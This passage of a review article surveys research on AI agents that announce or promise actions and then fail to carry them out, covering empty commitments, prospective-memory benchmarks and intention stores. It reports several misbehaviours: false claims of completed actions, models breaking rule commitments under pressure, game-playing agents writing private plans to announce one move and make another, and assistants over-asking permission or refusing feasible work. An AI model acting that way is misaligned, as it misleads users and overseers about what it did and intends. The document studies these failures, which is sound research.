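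Cheng and colleagues used a classifier like Sun and colleagues' to trace the errors of two of the models. In most cases, the classifier correctly predicted from the hidden states whether a tool was needed, but the model then did the opposite. Many of the errors occurred even when the classifier's prediction was nearly certain. Cheng and colleagues then used the prediction to force or block the token that opens a tool call. For Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, this reduced mismatches between need and action, including needless calls, from 37.83% to 14.75%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, call this failure the "Lazy Agent". By adjusting the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, they raised its score for correct tool use from 0.18 to 0.50 out of 1.

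Calling this a gap between knowing and doing slightly overstates the evidence. A classifier can find information in hidden states that the model itself never uses, as Okcu and colleagues showed for a different task. Cheng and colleagues also didn't study announcements. Their models could answer the question without the tool, and nobody had told the user to expect a call. The experiments make it plausible that a model can represent the need for a tool and fail to act on it, but they used small models on short questions and don't show how often a current coding agent announces an edit and stops.

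### Messages before tool calls

Developers could keep models from announcing steps they then skip by training them to work silently, but users like to know what a long-running agent is doing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a plan at the start and regular progress updates in "tool preambles", which are messages sent before its tool calls. OpenAI's guide for the model includes one prompt that asks for a structured plan before any tool call and a short narration of each edit, and another that tells the model to keep going until it has fully resolved the request.

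OpenAI's Codex guide gave nearly the opposite advice. It told developers moving to the Codex harness to remove all prompts for upfront plans, preambles and status updates, because these could make the model "stop abruptly before the rollout is complete" (a rollout is one run of the agent). The guide gave no figures and didn't explain why this happens. The stopping rule may be the reason, since a model asked for a status update may write the update and nothing else. The guide's recommended prompt fits this explanation. It tells the model to put its plan in the planning tool and not to message the user about it, and a tool call keeps the loop running.

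A later passage in the guide limits this advice to versions before gpt-5.3-codex, in which the system generates the updates and developers can't shape them by prompting. From gpt-5.3-codex on, developers can prompt for updates as they would with other GPT-5 models. The migration steps still contain the original warning without mentioning versions, so a developer who reads only those steps will remove prompts that newer models can follow.

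More recent guides focus on how the model ends its turn rather than how it announces steps. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* has no advice on preambles, but warns that repeating instructions such as "wait for approval" can make the model ask permission for safe, expected actions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the Astra version of that model may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear. The suggested prompt tells the model to carry out the step itself, if authorised, instead of ending on a plan or proposal. OpenAI presents its sample prompts as answers to behaviour it has seen in these models, so they evidently still stop on proposals, though a proposal at least shows the user that the model is waiting for a reply.

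Voice agents can't easily drop the announcement, because a caller who hears nothing may think the line is dead. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) labels each response that contains a tool call by whether a spoken message before the call is required, optional or disallowed. Its evaluation penalises premature promises and repeated filler. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) leaves the announcement to the software around the model. The model generates the tool call on a separate channel, and the software inserts a prewritten acknowledgement while the tool is executing. The caller hears that message only when a tool call is under way, but its fixed wording can't explain what the agent is doing.

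## Promises of work after the turn has ended

A user mentions that the rent is due, and a chat assistant replies, "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." The assistant can't keep that promise if its harness runs it only when the user writes, because its turn ends with the reply and nothing will start it again in the morning. The user, expecting the reminder, may not set one of their own.

### Testing a promise when the agent makes it

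The rent reminder is an empty commitment, and Tang and colleagues give a formal test for recognising one. They treat a promise as an action the agent owes the user, with a triggering condition and a time window. The promise is feasible if, once the condition holds, the agent can carry it out within that window through some sequence of available actions. To apply the test, an observer needs to know what tools the agent has, whether it can act after the turn, whether it can schedule later actions or react to events, whether it keeps memories between conversations, and whether it can give work to other people.

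A promise can fail the test in three ways, sometimes in more than one at once. In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the action, as when it says "I'll email you the summary" but can't send email. In a temporal failure, the action is due when the agent won't be running and nothing can start it, as with the rent reminder. In an agentive failure, someone else has to act and the agent can't commit them, as when it says "A colleague will call you back today" but can't open a ticket or pass the case to staff.

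Even if a promise passes the test, the agent may still have to make a tool call before the turn ends. Tang and colleagues call a promise backed by such a call "anchored". The table shows how they would label four versions of the rent reminder.

| Reminder tool available | What the assistant writes | Reminder call made | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." | No | Empty commitment |
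| Yes | "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." | No | Unanchored promise |
| Yes | "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." | Yes | Anchored promise |
| Yes or no | "Done! Reminder set for 9 am." | No | False action claim |

The first three replies have identical wording, so the user can't tell them apart, but a developer can by checking the tool list and the log of a single turn. Developers can therefore test for these failures before releasing an agent. The test checks only that the agent called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would still count as anchored.

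### How often assistants make such promises

To measure the failures, Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Others ask the assistant to watch for an event, have someone call back, deliver something later, or remember a fact for the next conversation. They tested four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) in five setups with simulated tools. The figures below are for a general assistant whose instructions did not specify whether it would run again. A response failed if it contained an empty commitment, an unanchored promise or a false action claim.

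| Tools | Failed responses |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools only (clock, calculator, document search) | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and memory between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and tickets for human staff | 23.7% |

Of the responses without tools, 37.2% contained an empty commitment and 8.7% a false action claim. Another 41.2% were honest, either declining the request or telling the user how to get the result themselves. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3.

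Each added tool mainly removed the failures it addressed. Without tools, 54.8% of promises failed because the agent wouldn't be running at the right time. With a scheduler, only 0.2% failed for that reason. But models with a scheduler still promised to send emails or remember preferences, and 32.1% of their promises failed because no tool could do what they had promised. With the memory tool, 10.4% of responses falsely claimed a completed action, typically that the assistant had saved a preference when it had never written it to memory.

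An agent with a scheduler can also make unanchored promises, which are feasible but lack the tool call needed to keep them. Of the feasible promises that needed a tool call, 16.4% were unanchored. More than half of these were in replies that mainly asked for missing details, such as what time to send the reminder, so the agent was reasonably waiting for an answer. Excluding those replies, the rate was 7.6% (95% interval 4.1% to 11.8%), ranging from zero for Gemma to 9.6% for Llama.

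Llama backed 77.1% of its responses with a scheduler call, far more than any other model. Qwen declined 15.0% of the requests it could have carried out. A model can avoid unkept promises by refusing work, so Tang and colleagues report over-refusal alongside failure, including for the three fixes they tested.

These rates depend on an automatic checker. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, extracts the promises from each response without seeing which tools the agent had. Fixed rules then decide whether most of the promises are feasible and anchored, and GPT-6.1 Sol answers a few other questions, such as whether the response claims a completed action. Two people labelled 300 of the responses to test the checker. It caught 92% of the failures they found (its recall), but they agreed with only 69% of the failures it reported (its precision). Its typical mistake was to classify an honest refusal or a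 clarifying question as an empty commitment.

Tang and colleagues therefore give a conservative estimate that at least 31.5% of responses without tools failed. This discounts the reported failures by the share that were false alarms and adds nothing for failures the checker missed. They estimated that share from a sample across all five setups, so the figure assumes that it was about the same in the setup without tools.

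The choice of requests matters at least as much. Tang and colleagues wrote 153 of the 293 requests using templates. They had searched two large collections of chat logs for real examples, but none passed review. The other requests came from 114 commands to voice assistants and 26 messages to customer support. Without tools, the models failed on 51.7% of the template requests, 26.2% of the voice commands and 12.0% of the support messages, averaged over the general assistant and a customer-service version.

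The gap is largely due to what the requests ask for. The models failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something for next time, almost all of which came from the templates. They failed on 28% of reminder requests, none of which came from the templates. The headline rate of 45.9% therefore depends on this mix of requests, and a developer whose users mostly want reminders should expect a lower rate. The conservative figure for the voice commands alone is 18.0%.

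Such promises used to be rare in ordinary chat. Tang and colleagues also sampled 49,368 replies from 2023 and 2024, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assistants without tools. They ran the checker on every reply whose wording suggested a promise or a completed action, and on a random selection of the rest. They estimated 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, but when people checked 49 of the flagged cases, only 7 were real. Most of the others were promises inside a story or email the user had asked for, or descriptions of what the assistant was about to do in the same reply. Correcting for these false positives lowers the estimate to about 0.39 per 1,000. Few of those users asked for anything to happen later, so the low rate is weak evidence of how the assistants would have handled such a request.

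GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than the smaller models when Tang and colleagues tested it on the same requests. Without tools, it failed in 4.4% of responses and was honest about its limits in 81.6%. Across all setups, it made no false action claims in 5,860 responses. With a scheduler, it failed to make a call for only 1.2% of the promises that needed one. But it backed only 34.8% of its responses with a call, compared with 54.8% for the smaller models, often because it asked a question first. Its low failure rate is plausible but has not been independently checked, because GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own responses and the people who checked the labels saw only responses from the other four models.

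### Remembering to act when the trigger arrives

Suppose the billing agent uses a scheduler to back its promise to check tonight's run. The harness will start the agent again, but the agent must still recognise that it is time to do the check and then do it, perhaps after a lot of other work. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory, as distinct from retrospective memory, the ability to recall something when asked. Someone who can say that they take a pill at nine but regularly forgets to take it has a problem only with prospective memory.

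*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests agents on a simulated week of 80 steps, adapted from a board-game-style test that psychologists use with people. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, picks one of three everyday activities to move the day along, and may select actions from a menu that mixes tasks from its agenda with decoys. At one breakfast, for example, the menu lists taking an antibiotic, finishing an intake form and cleaning a mug, but only the antibiotic is due.

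Some triggers appear in the scene, but the agent has to look for others. It sees the time only if it checks the clock, and 15 tasks depend on news in a channel such as email or an appointment portal. During the week, 11 updates cancel, replace or reschedule tasks.

The main score, Set-F1, penalises both missed and unwarranted actions:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due actions the agent selected over the week, FP is the number of actions it selected that were not due, and FN is the number of due actions it did not select. If three actions are due and the agent selects two of them and nothing else, those choices score 80%. If it selects one of them and a decoy, they score 40%. An agent can't score well by selecting the entire menu at every step or by doing nothing.

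Liu and Gabriel ran eight models on the same week, once in each setup. Without any aid, the models averaged 60.0%. A to-do list that the model rewrote at every step raised the average to 62.8%. The best setup, at 65.1%, let the agent switch on a periodic message suggesting that it check the channels. The paper's abstract attributes the 65.1% to a GPT-5.4 agent, but in the detailed results it is the average of all eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup, the highest of any run.

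Frequent reminders didn't help overall. When the software sent the message every 30 minutes instead of leaving it optional, the average fell to 57.8%, and the eight models together took 489 actions that weren't due, up from 178.

The agents struggled with tasks that resemble long-standing promises. No setup averaged more than 50.0% on tasks the agent had learned of on an earlier day, or more than 47.2% on tasks whose instructions had changed. In one run, Qwen3-32B checked the clock and took a routine medication due at 11:00, but it skipped another task that an update had moved to the same time. The agents did even worse on tasks that required checking a channel other than the clock. No single-agent setup completed more than 15.8% of these on time. GPT-5.4 missed one because it never looked at the library's notices.

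PM-Bench gives the agent considerable help, because the menu names every possible action and the instructions warn that some triggers are hidden. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that help. In one of its 1,265 tasks, a user mentions early in a conversation that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi. The conversation moves on, and later the user writes that they have arrived. The model should remind them about the cello, although they never asked for a reminder and no menu suggests one. Other tasks involve deadlines, rules the user has set, interrupted work, and security checks that a programmer has switched off temporarily.

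Zhang and colleagues also vary the final message. In the overloaded version, the user adds an unrelated request. In the negative version, an earlier turn has already removed the problem, so the model should not mention it.

| Model | Reminded when it should | Reminded despite another request | Stayed silent when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

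GPT-5.2 almost never missed a needed reminder, but it gave an unneeded one more than half the time. In daily use, people may learn to ignore reminders that are usually unneeded. GPT-4o instead missed needed reminders, especially when it had something else to answer.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models about the information directly, for example where the cello was, to find out whether they had lost it. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. It gave the reminder unprompted over 90% of the time when the conversation contained little besides the two relevant messages, but under 40% of the time at the greatest length. So the model could still retrieve the fact when asked, but without a direct question it often failed to connect the fact with the new message.

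Reminders are much more reliable when the user explicitly asks for them. In the tasks about where things are or what state they are in, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder 57.4% of the time when the user only mentioned the fact, and every time when the user also asked for a heads-up. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, those rates fell to 31.5% and 80.6%. An agent that has written "I'll remind you" has a similarly explicit statement in its context, so the main TriggerBench scores probably make promises look harder to keep than they are. Even with an explicit request, though, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder only 60.2% of the time in the shorter conversations when the final message also contained another task.

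### Storing intentions as records

An agent that keeps its intentions only in the conversation has to find them again at every step. The harness can instead hold them in a separate store. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, write each intention as a record with three fields:

*I* = (*φ*, *α*, *σ*)

Here *φ* is the trigger, *α* is the action and *σ* is the status, which is pending, done or canceled. For the billing agent's promise, the trigger would be the end of tonight's run, the action would be to check that the program accepted 29 February, and the status would be pending. At any step, the actions the agent should take are those of the pending records whose triggers the evidence satisfies:

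*D* = {*α* : (*φ*, *α*, *σ*) is in the store, *σ* = pending, and the evidence satisfies *φ*}

Zhao and Wu's system goes through four operations at every step:

1. Form: the model finds new commitments in the text and fills in a record for each.
2. Revise: the model looks for changes to existing records, and ordinary code applies them by rewriting the trigger, replacing the action or marking the record as canceled.
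3. Filter: code sets aside records that can't be due yet, for example because their time hasn't come.
4. Decide: the model may check hidden channels, then selects the actions that are due, and code marks their records as done.

The model never has to manage the whole list at once. It answers small questions about language, while the code keeps the list in order. Zhao and Wu tested the store on PM-Bench without training any of the models:

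| Model | Set-F1 without the store | Set-F1 with the store |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 66.2% |

With the store, DeepSeek-Chat completed all seven tasks from earlier days; without it, the model missed 57.1% of them. The store also lengthened the run from 1.3 minutes to 16.4 and increased the input to the main model to about two and a half times as much.

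The six ordinary agent memory systems that Zhao and Wu tried with DeepSeek-Chat scored between 46.5% and 58.3%, all below the model with no store. These systems mostly retrieve notes that resemble the current situation, so they can return a note about a task that is not yet due or that the user has canceled. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite problem in TriggerBench, where a message such as "I've arrived" has so little in common with the earlier remark about the cello that the search may miss the remark. Adding this kind of search to GPT-4.1 lowered its overall accuracy from 60.0% to 51.6%.

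Zhao and Wu's improvement is large, but they tested it on only one benchmark and did not remove the four operations one at a time to see which of them mattered. Their records also closely match the way PM-Bench defines its tasks, including the three kinds of update, and promises in real conversations may not fit the fields so neatly. They treat 65.1% as the best published result, but that figure is the average of eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%, so DeepSeek-Chat with the store leads it by 3.8 points rather than 17.8, and Gemma-E2B is well behind GPT-5.4. PM-Bench also starts the agent at every step. Outside the simulation, an agent with a perfect record of tonight's check could still miss it if there were no scheduler to start the agent.

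An agent can record a user's goal and choose the action only when the time comes. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) store the goal, any condition on it, whether it recurs, and links to the messages it came from. If a user wants slides shared once someone has approved them, a later discussion of revisions is related to the request but isn't an approval, so the agent should wait. For each intention it examines, the model decides whether to act, look for a missing fact, or wait. It can also decide that the user's goal has already been met or withdrawn.

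On PM-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 52.2% to 76.0% and GPT-4o from 47.8% to 70.1%. In the Claude test, the system could learn from the benchmark's own scoring after each simulated day, which few agents would be able to do in practice. GPT-4o had no such feedback on this test. The memory agent from *Remember When It Matters*, which sends the acting model reminders, came close in the same comparison, with 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 69.1% for GPT-4o.

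Bei and colleagues also tested their system with parts switched off. When it discarded all pending intentions at each new event, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by only 2.17 points. The acting model still had its own context, so storing intentions over time can't explain most of the improvement. The check on whether the evidence supports acting now may explain more of it. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing the messages linked to an intention with the same amount of recent text lowered the score by 8.45 points and more than doubled the false alarm rate.

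False alarms also rose for both Claude models when the system kept one-off intentions after the agent had acted on them, since the agent could then do the same job twice. The system normally removes these intentions as soon as the agent acts, but as Bei and colleagues point out, this doesn't verify that the user's goal was achieved. If the billing agent opened the wrong night's log, the system would still remove its promise from the list.

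## Broken promises to users and to other agents

An agent with a scheduler and a complete record of its intentions can still break a promise. Some promises don't need those aids. The billing agent, having agreed to ask before changing anything outside the billing folder, only has to write a message and wait for the answer. If it edits a shared settings file without asking, it may have lost track of the agreement, misjudged what the agreement covered, or agreed while already planning to do otherwise.

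Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart in two settings. In one, a model tells a user that it will follow the rules and then comes under pressure to break them. In the other, a model playing a game tells the other players what move it will make and then chooses its move in private.

### Commitments to follow the rules

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable an agent's answer is when it is asked whether it will follow a company's policies. They mainly wanted to know whether an agent behaves the same after its operator replaces its model but keeps the persona, memories and rules. They ran three open-weight models through scenarios from 12 regulated fields.

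In each run, the researchers first asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The model then read a scenario and chose from a list of options, only some of which complied with the rules. Some scenarios added an urgent deadline, a pushy manager or an argument that the rule was not legitimate. Finally, the researchers challenged the choice in a follow-up message, and the model answered again. A judging model rated the first answer from 1 (no commitment to the rules) to 5 (absolute commitment) and checked whether the last choice complied.

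| Model | Average commitment | Runs that broke the rules | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 6.2% | 3.9% to 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 5.5% | 3.1% to 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.98 | 2.9% | 1.1% to 5.0% |

Every run scored at least 4 for commitment, including those that later broke the rules. An operator who saw only the first answers would have passed all three models and could not have picked out the runs that went wrong. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, a score that hardly varies can't predict anything, so the gap they measure between word and deed is just the rate of violations. They suggest that a question about a particular rule might have drawn more varied answers. They asked the opening question in every run, so the experiment can't show whether making a promise helped a model keep it.

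The persona partly explains the strong words. It described the agent as an assistant for whom rules are non-negotiable and gave it three invented memories of resisting pressure. But the models made equally strong commitments without it. Its effect on their choices was much less uniform, raising Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points and making no clear difference to the other two.

These failures are weak evidence of intent. The model could have kept its word, because a compliant option was on the list, but its promise was only general, and it may have picked a forbidden option because it misunderstood the policy. The published rates cover only the choice after the challenge, so they don't separate models that gave in from models that were wrong from the start. The models also only picked options from a list, which is quite different from an agent editing a file it had agreed to leave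 alone.

### A public announcement and a private move

In a game, the researcher knows what every move is worth to every player, and so can tell whether breaking a promise paid. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, used six well-known games, among them the Diner's Dilemma. A group of diners agrees to split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and adds $8 to the bill, while a cheap one is worth $5 and adds $2. Each diner publicly announces a dish and then orders in private, without seeing the others' orders. With five diners, one diner's payoff is as follows:

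| Your order | The other four order cheap | The other four order expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $3.00 | −$1.80 |
| Expensive | $6.80 | $2.00 |

The expensive dish leaves you $3.80 better off in both columns, because you enjoy it $5 more and pay only a fifth of the extra $6. If all five diners reason this way, each ends up with $2 instead of the $3 they would have had if everyone had ordered the cheap dish.

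The incentive to break an announcement is the most a player could gain by departing from it, assuming that the others do as they announced:

Γᵢ = max over *a* of *u*ᵢ(*a*, *p*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ, *p*₋ᵢ)

Here *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, *p*ᵢ is the move that player announced, and *p*₋ᵢ is the moves the others announced. Γᵢ is $3.80 for a diner who announced the cheap dish and zero for one who announced the expensive dish.

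Shi and colleagues count any difference between a player's announcement and move as a lie, then classify it by its effect on the player and on the group. Ordering an expensive meal after announcing a cheap one is selfish, since it benefits the player and raises everyone's bill. Other lies help the whole group. In a fishing game, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. If one has announced two fish and the others four each, the total would be ten and everyone would get nothing. If the first player catches one fish instead of two, the lake survives and that player gets a fish, so the researchers classify the lie as "win-win".

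### Announcements that the models did not write

The researchers assigned every announcement themselves. They told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual move and brief reasoning. This let them test nine models in the same set of situations, in groups of three to five players.

On average, the models did not do what they had announced in 56.6% of situations, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When they could tell a win-win lie, one that hurt nobody, they did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for selfish lies. In games such as the Diner's Dilemma, however, the only profitable lie is a selfish one.

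Shi and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 judge whether the models' explanations showed awareness of the broken announcement. Of 20,428 explanations, 49.6% never mentioned the announcement and another 4.3% mentioned it without acknowledging the change. In 29.8%, the model acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". In the remaining 16.3%, the model openly treated the change as a broken promise or reasoned about it strategically.

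The paper concludes that most of the nine models usually break promises without expressing awareness of it, but this holds for only four of the nine if a neutral acknowledgement counts as awareness. The models also differ widely. GPT-5-mini left the announcement out of 83% of its explanations, while Qwen3-235B left it out of only 19%.

The models' explanations may not reveal why they acted as they did. In one fishing game, researchers assigned Claude Sonnet 4.5 an announcement of zero fish, and it caught five. It explained, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more," giving a motive for a choice the researchers had made. A model that can invent a scheme after the fact can presumably also omit a real one from its explanation.

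### Plans written before the announcement

Largely the same researchers then let the models write their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, placed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in groups of five, which played the same six games for ten rounds. A round went as follows:

1. Each agent wrote a private plan, stating the move it intended, what it would say in public and how it would react to the others.
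2. The agents made their announcements one after another, and each could see the earlier ones and its own plan.
3. Each agent chose its move in private, with all the announcements and its own plan in the prompt.
4. The agents saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The ratings went into the next round's planning prompt.

An agent breaks an announcement when its move differs from what it announced. The study calls a broken announcement premeditated if it also differed from the agent's plan. The premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that were premeditated.

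In groups of five copies of one model, the agents broke about 49% of their announcements, and about 79% of those breaks were premeditated. Both figures depend heavily on the game:

| Model | Game | Announcements broken | Of these, premeditated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 99.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Diner's Dilemma | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Diner's Dilemma | 26.7% | 98% |
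| GPT-5.2 | Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Volunteer's Dilemma | 65.7% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Volunteer's Dilemma | 61.9% | 44% |

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player who volunteers gets nothing, the others get $1 each, and everyone loses $5 if nobody volunteers, so the best move depends on what the others do. The study calls late changes of plan "impulsive", but that label may be unfair when an agent announces it will volunteer and then changes its mind because someone else offers. Other players' plans give an agent no such reason to switch in the Diner's Dilemma, where the expensive dish always has the higher payoff.

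A high rate of false announcements doesn't show that anyone was cheated. The GPT agents announced cheap dishes, ordered expensive ones, and earned $2 each. In nearly every round, the Llama agents announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, so they earned almost $3 each. Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second. Its earnings stayed at about $2, so it kept ordering the expensive dish but now usually announced it. In the Weakest Link game, where the lowest effort in the group sets the reward, Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements and earned the maximum.

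### What each prompt asks for

In one study, models that broke a promise often didn't mention doing so, while in the other, they had usually planned to break it. The two findings are compatible because the researchers asked for different things. In the one-shot games, a model never had to decide what to announce, so it had no false announcement to plan. It was asked for a brief reason for its move, and a sentence about payoffs was a complete answer. A reason that omits the announcement shows only that the model didn't write about it.

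In the planning step of the repeated games, the researchers prompt the agent to write what it will do and then, separately, what it will say in public. A model that intends to order the expensive dish but announce the cheap one has to write down both intentions, so the researchers can see the difference. They did not score awareness in the explanations that accompanied the final moves. The same agent could therefore write a deceptive plan in the first step and justify its order in the third without mentioning the announcement, and this would fit both findings.

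The separate questions may also encourage the behaviour they record. A prompt that asks for an intended move and a public statement, and adds that nobody else will see the plan, implies that the two may differ. The harness then shows the model its plan again before it moves. Recent text in the context strongly affects a model's next action, so some of the follow-through may come from that reminder. Neither study ran the same game with and without the planning step, so the size of the effect is unknown.

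Even so, the repeated games provide evidence of intent that the billing example lacks. A GPT agent may write that it will order the expensive dish, then tell the others it will order the cheap one, and then order the expensive one. This is close to the ordinary meaning of a lie, because the agent wrote the contrary plan before its announcement. Shi and colleagues deliberately call it self-reported premeditation, because a written plan is also model output and may not reflect the process that produced the move.

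### When different models share a table

In further runs, Shi and colleagues put one agent running a different model into a group of four. The table shows average earnings per round in the Diner's Dilemma when that agent announced first.

| Group | The single agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | $0.82 | $2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | $0.02 | $2.62 |
| One Claude, four GPT | $2.00 | $2.00 |
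| One GPT, four Llama | $4.15 | $2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llama | $5.99 | $1.95 |

The paper attributes this to differences in how the models treat announcements. Llama acts as if other agents' announcements were binding, even though it often breaks its own, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. When the other agents announce that they will order cheap dishes, Llama orders a cheap dish, but the others order expensive ones and Llama helps pay for them. Letting Llama announce last, after hearing the others, increased its losses.

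Some of the detailed results fit this account. In the El Farol game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go. Four Llama agents regularly announced that they would go and then stayed at home. The one Claude agent playing with them earned $7.40 a round, which it could do only by going most of the time. It would have stayed at home if it had believed the announcements, so it didn't treat them as binding, though it may have learned this from earlier rounds.

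The evidence about Llama is weaker. In the Diner's Dilemma, a player who orders the cheap dish gives up $3.80, regardless of what anyone announced. Llama's losses therefore show that it ordered the cheap dish more often than its companions, but not that it did so because it believed them. Its trust ratings of the GPT agents averaged between 1.2 and 1.8, on a scale where 1 means that the other player will definitely defect or lie.

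The researchers also measured how often one agent's order matched another's announcement. In the groups from the table, Llama's orders matched GPT's announcements 52% of the time and GPT's matched Llama's 43% of the time, as the explanation predicts. With Claude the figures were 55% and 80%, contrary to the prediction. Some of those matches are surely coincidences, though. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llamas earned $2.85 more per round than the GPTs.

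Developers can safely conclude that the mix of models affects who gains, sometimes by several dollars a round, and that testing one model alone won't reveal this effect. The claim that Llama treats the messages it receives as true needs a more direct test.

### Agreements abandoned in negotiation

In the announcement games, each player announces only its own plans, whereas agents that negotiate must agree on a joint plan and each carry out part of it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied pairs of agents that shared a limited stock of resources, such as wood and stone, which each needed for private projects. The agents exchanged up to five messages each and then submitted their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, neither got anything. The study covered 2,880 rounds and used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5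 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

A judging model found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds in which the two agents asked for too much. More than half of the abandoned agreements, however, were in rounds where the agents did not ask for too much. These labels are approximate, because the judge and human readers agreed only moderately on a sample of 40 rounds.

The agents also kept a private scratchpad, and Yao and colleagues found two recurring patterns when they read the transcripts by hand. In the first, which they call proposer amnesia, an agent suggests a split and then works out a purchase from scratch, without mentioning its suggestion in its notes. In the second, an agent proposes a plan and its partner accepts, but the agent switches to an option that earns it more once it notices one.

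In the first pattern, the plan seems to stop guiding the agent partway through a run, while in the second the agent seems to act out of ordinary self-interest. The study doesn't report how common each pattern is, and it leaves distinguishing communication breakdowns from rational defection to later work. Under the game's rules, though, an agent that exceeds the agreed split usually risks its own reward too, because both agents get nothing if their joint order is too large. For the agreements that ended this way, a lapse or miscalculation therefore seems at least as likely as deliberate defection.

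Hidden information doesn't explain the broken agreements either. Yao and colleagues repeated the games for one pairing, GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash, and let each agent see the other's projects from the start. The agents made excessive requests less often (8.1% of rounds, down from 12.3%), but the rate of abandoned agreements fell only slightly, from 14.8% to 13.8%.

Talking still helped, even though agents sometimes broke their promises. Where the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk achieved 63.2% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18.0% for pairs that could not.

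### The objection that talk is cheap

A game theorist might find the broken announcements unremarkable. They were free to make and bound nobody, which economists call cheap talk. In both announcement studies, the prompts gave each model the goal of maximising its payout. They also used the language of announcing, never promising, and set no penalty for a change of mind. A player who wants money should order the expensive dish whatever it said beforehand, and a sensible listener should expect that. On this view, the behaviour the researchers called deception was good play.

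The design of the one-shot study allows a check on this. The researchers paired every possible announcement by the model with every situation among the other players. A player whose choice took no account of its own announcement would therefore match it by luck, half the time in the three games with two moves and a sixth of the time in the three games with six moves. Its average rate of deviation would be

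½ × (1/2 + 5/6) = 2/3

GPT-5-mini deviated in 66.7% of situations, and its results for the separate games follow the same pattern of a half and five-sixths, so it played exactly as the objection describes. But seven of the nine models deviated less often than that, and Qwen3-30B less than half as often. For most models, then, the announcement somewhat influenced the later move, even though the researchers had written it and breaking it carried no penalty. Because the models were told to maximise their payout, it is more useful to compare the average of 56.6% with two-thirds than with zero.

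The objection is weaker against the repeated games. Self-interest explains why an agent orders the expensive dish, but not why it first says that it will order the cheap one. If nobody believes announcements, a false one earns the agent no more than an honest one would. Claude's results support this, since its agents earned about $2 a round both when all their announcements were false and when most were true. When an agent writes in its private plan that it is making an announcement to win the others' trust, calling the announcement cheap talk doesn't make it honest.

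The objection does limit how far the figures generalise. Kang and colleagues gave their models rules to follow and saw violations in a few percent of runs, while models told to maximise a payout broke about half of their announcements. The tasks and models also differ, but the instructions are an obvious possible cause of much of the gap. Shi and colleagues warn against citing their rates as estimates for deployed systems. The most helpful test would be to penalise broken announcements or tell the models outright that an announcement is binding, but both announcement studies leave this for later work. If the false announcements then disappeared, the models had probably been treating them as part of the game.

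## What skipped steps do to trust and to reproducible work

A person who hands work to an agent often doesn't learn whether it did what it announced, whereas agents in a repeated game learn this about each other after every round. In the billing example, the user knows that the agent planned to run the tests, sees its message about the corrected leap-year check, and tells the finance team that the program is ready for tonight's run, relying on tests the agent never ran. If the correction is wrong, the team finds out when the invoices fail. If it is right, probably nobody learns that the agent skipped the tests, and the user may trust its next plan a little more.

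### What users complain about

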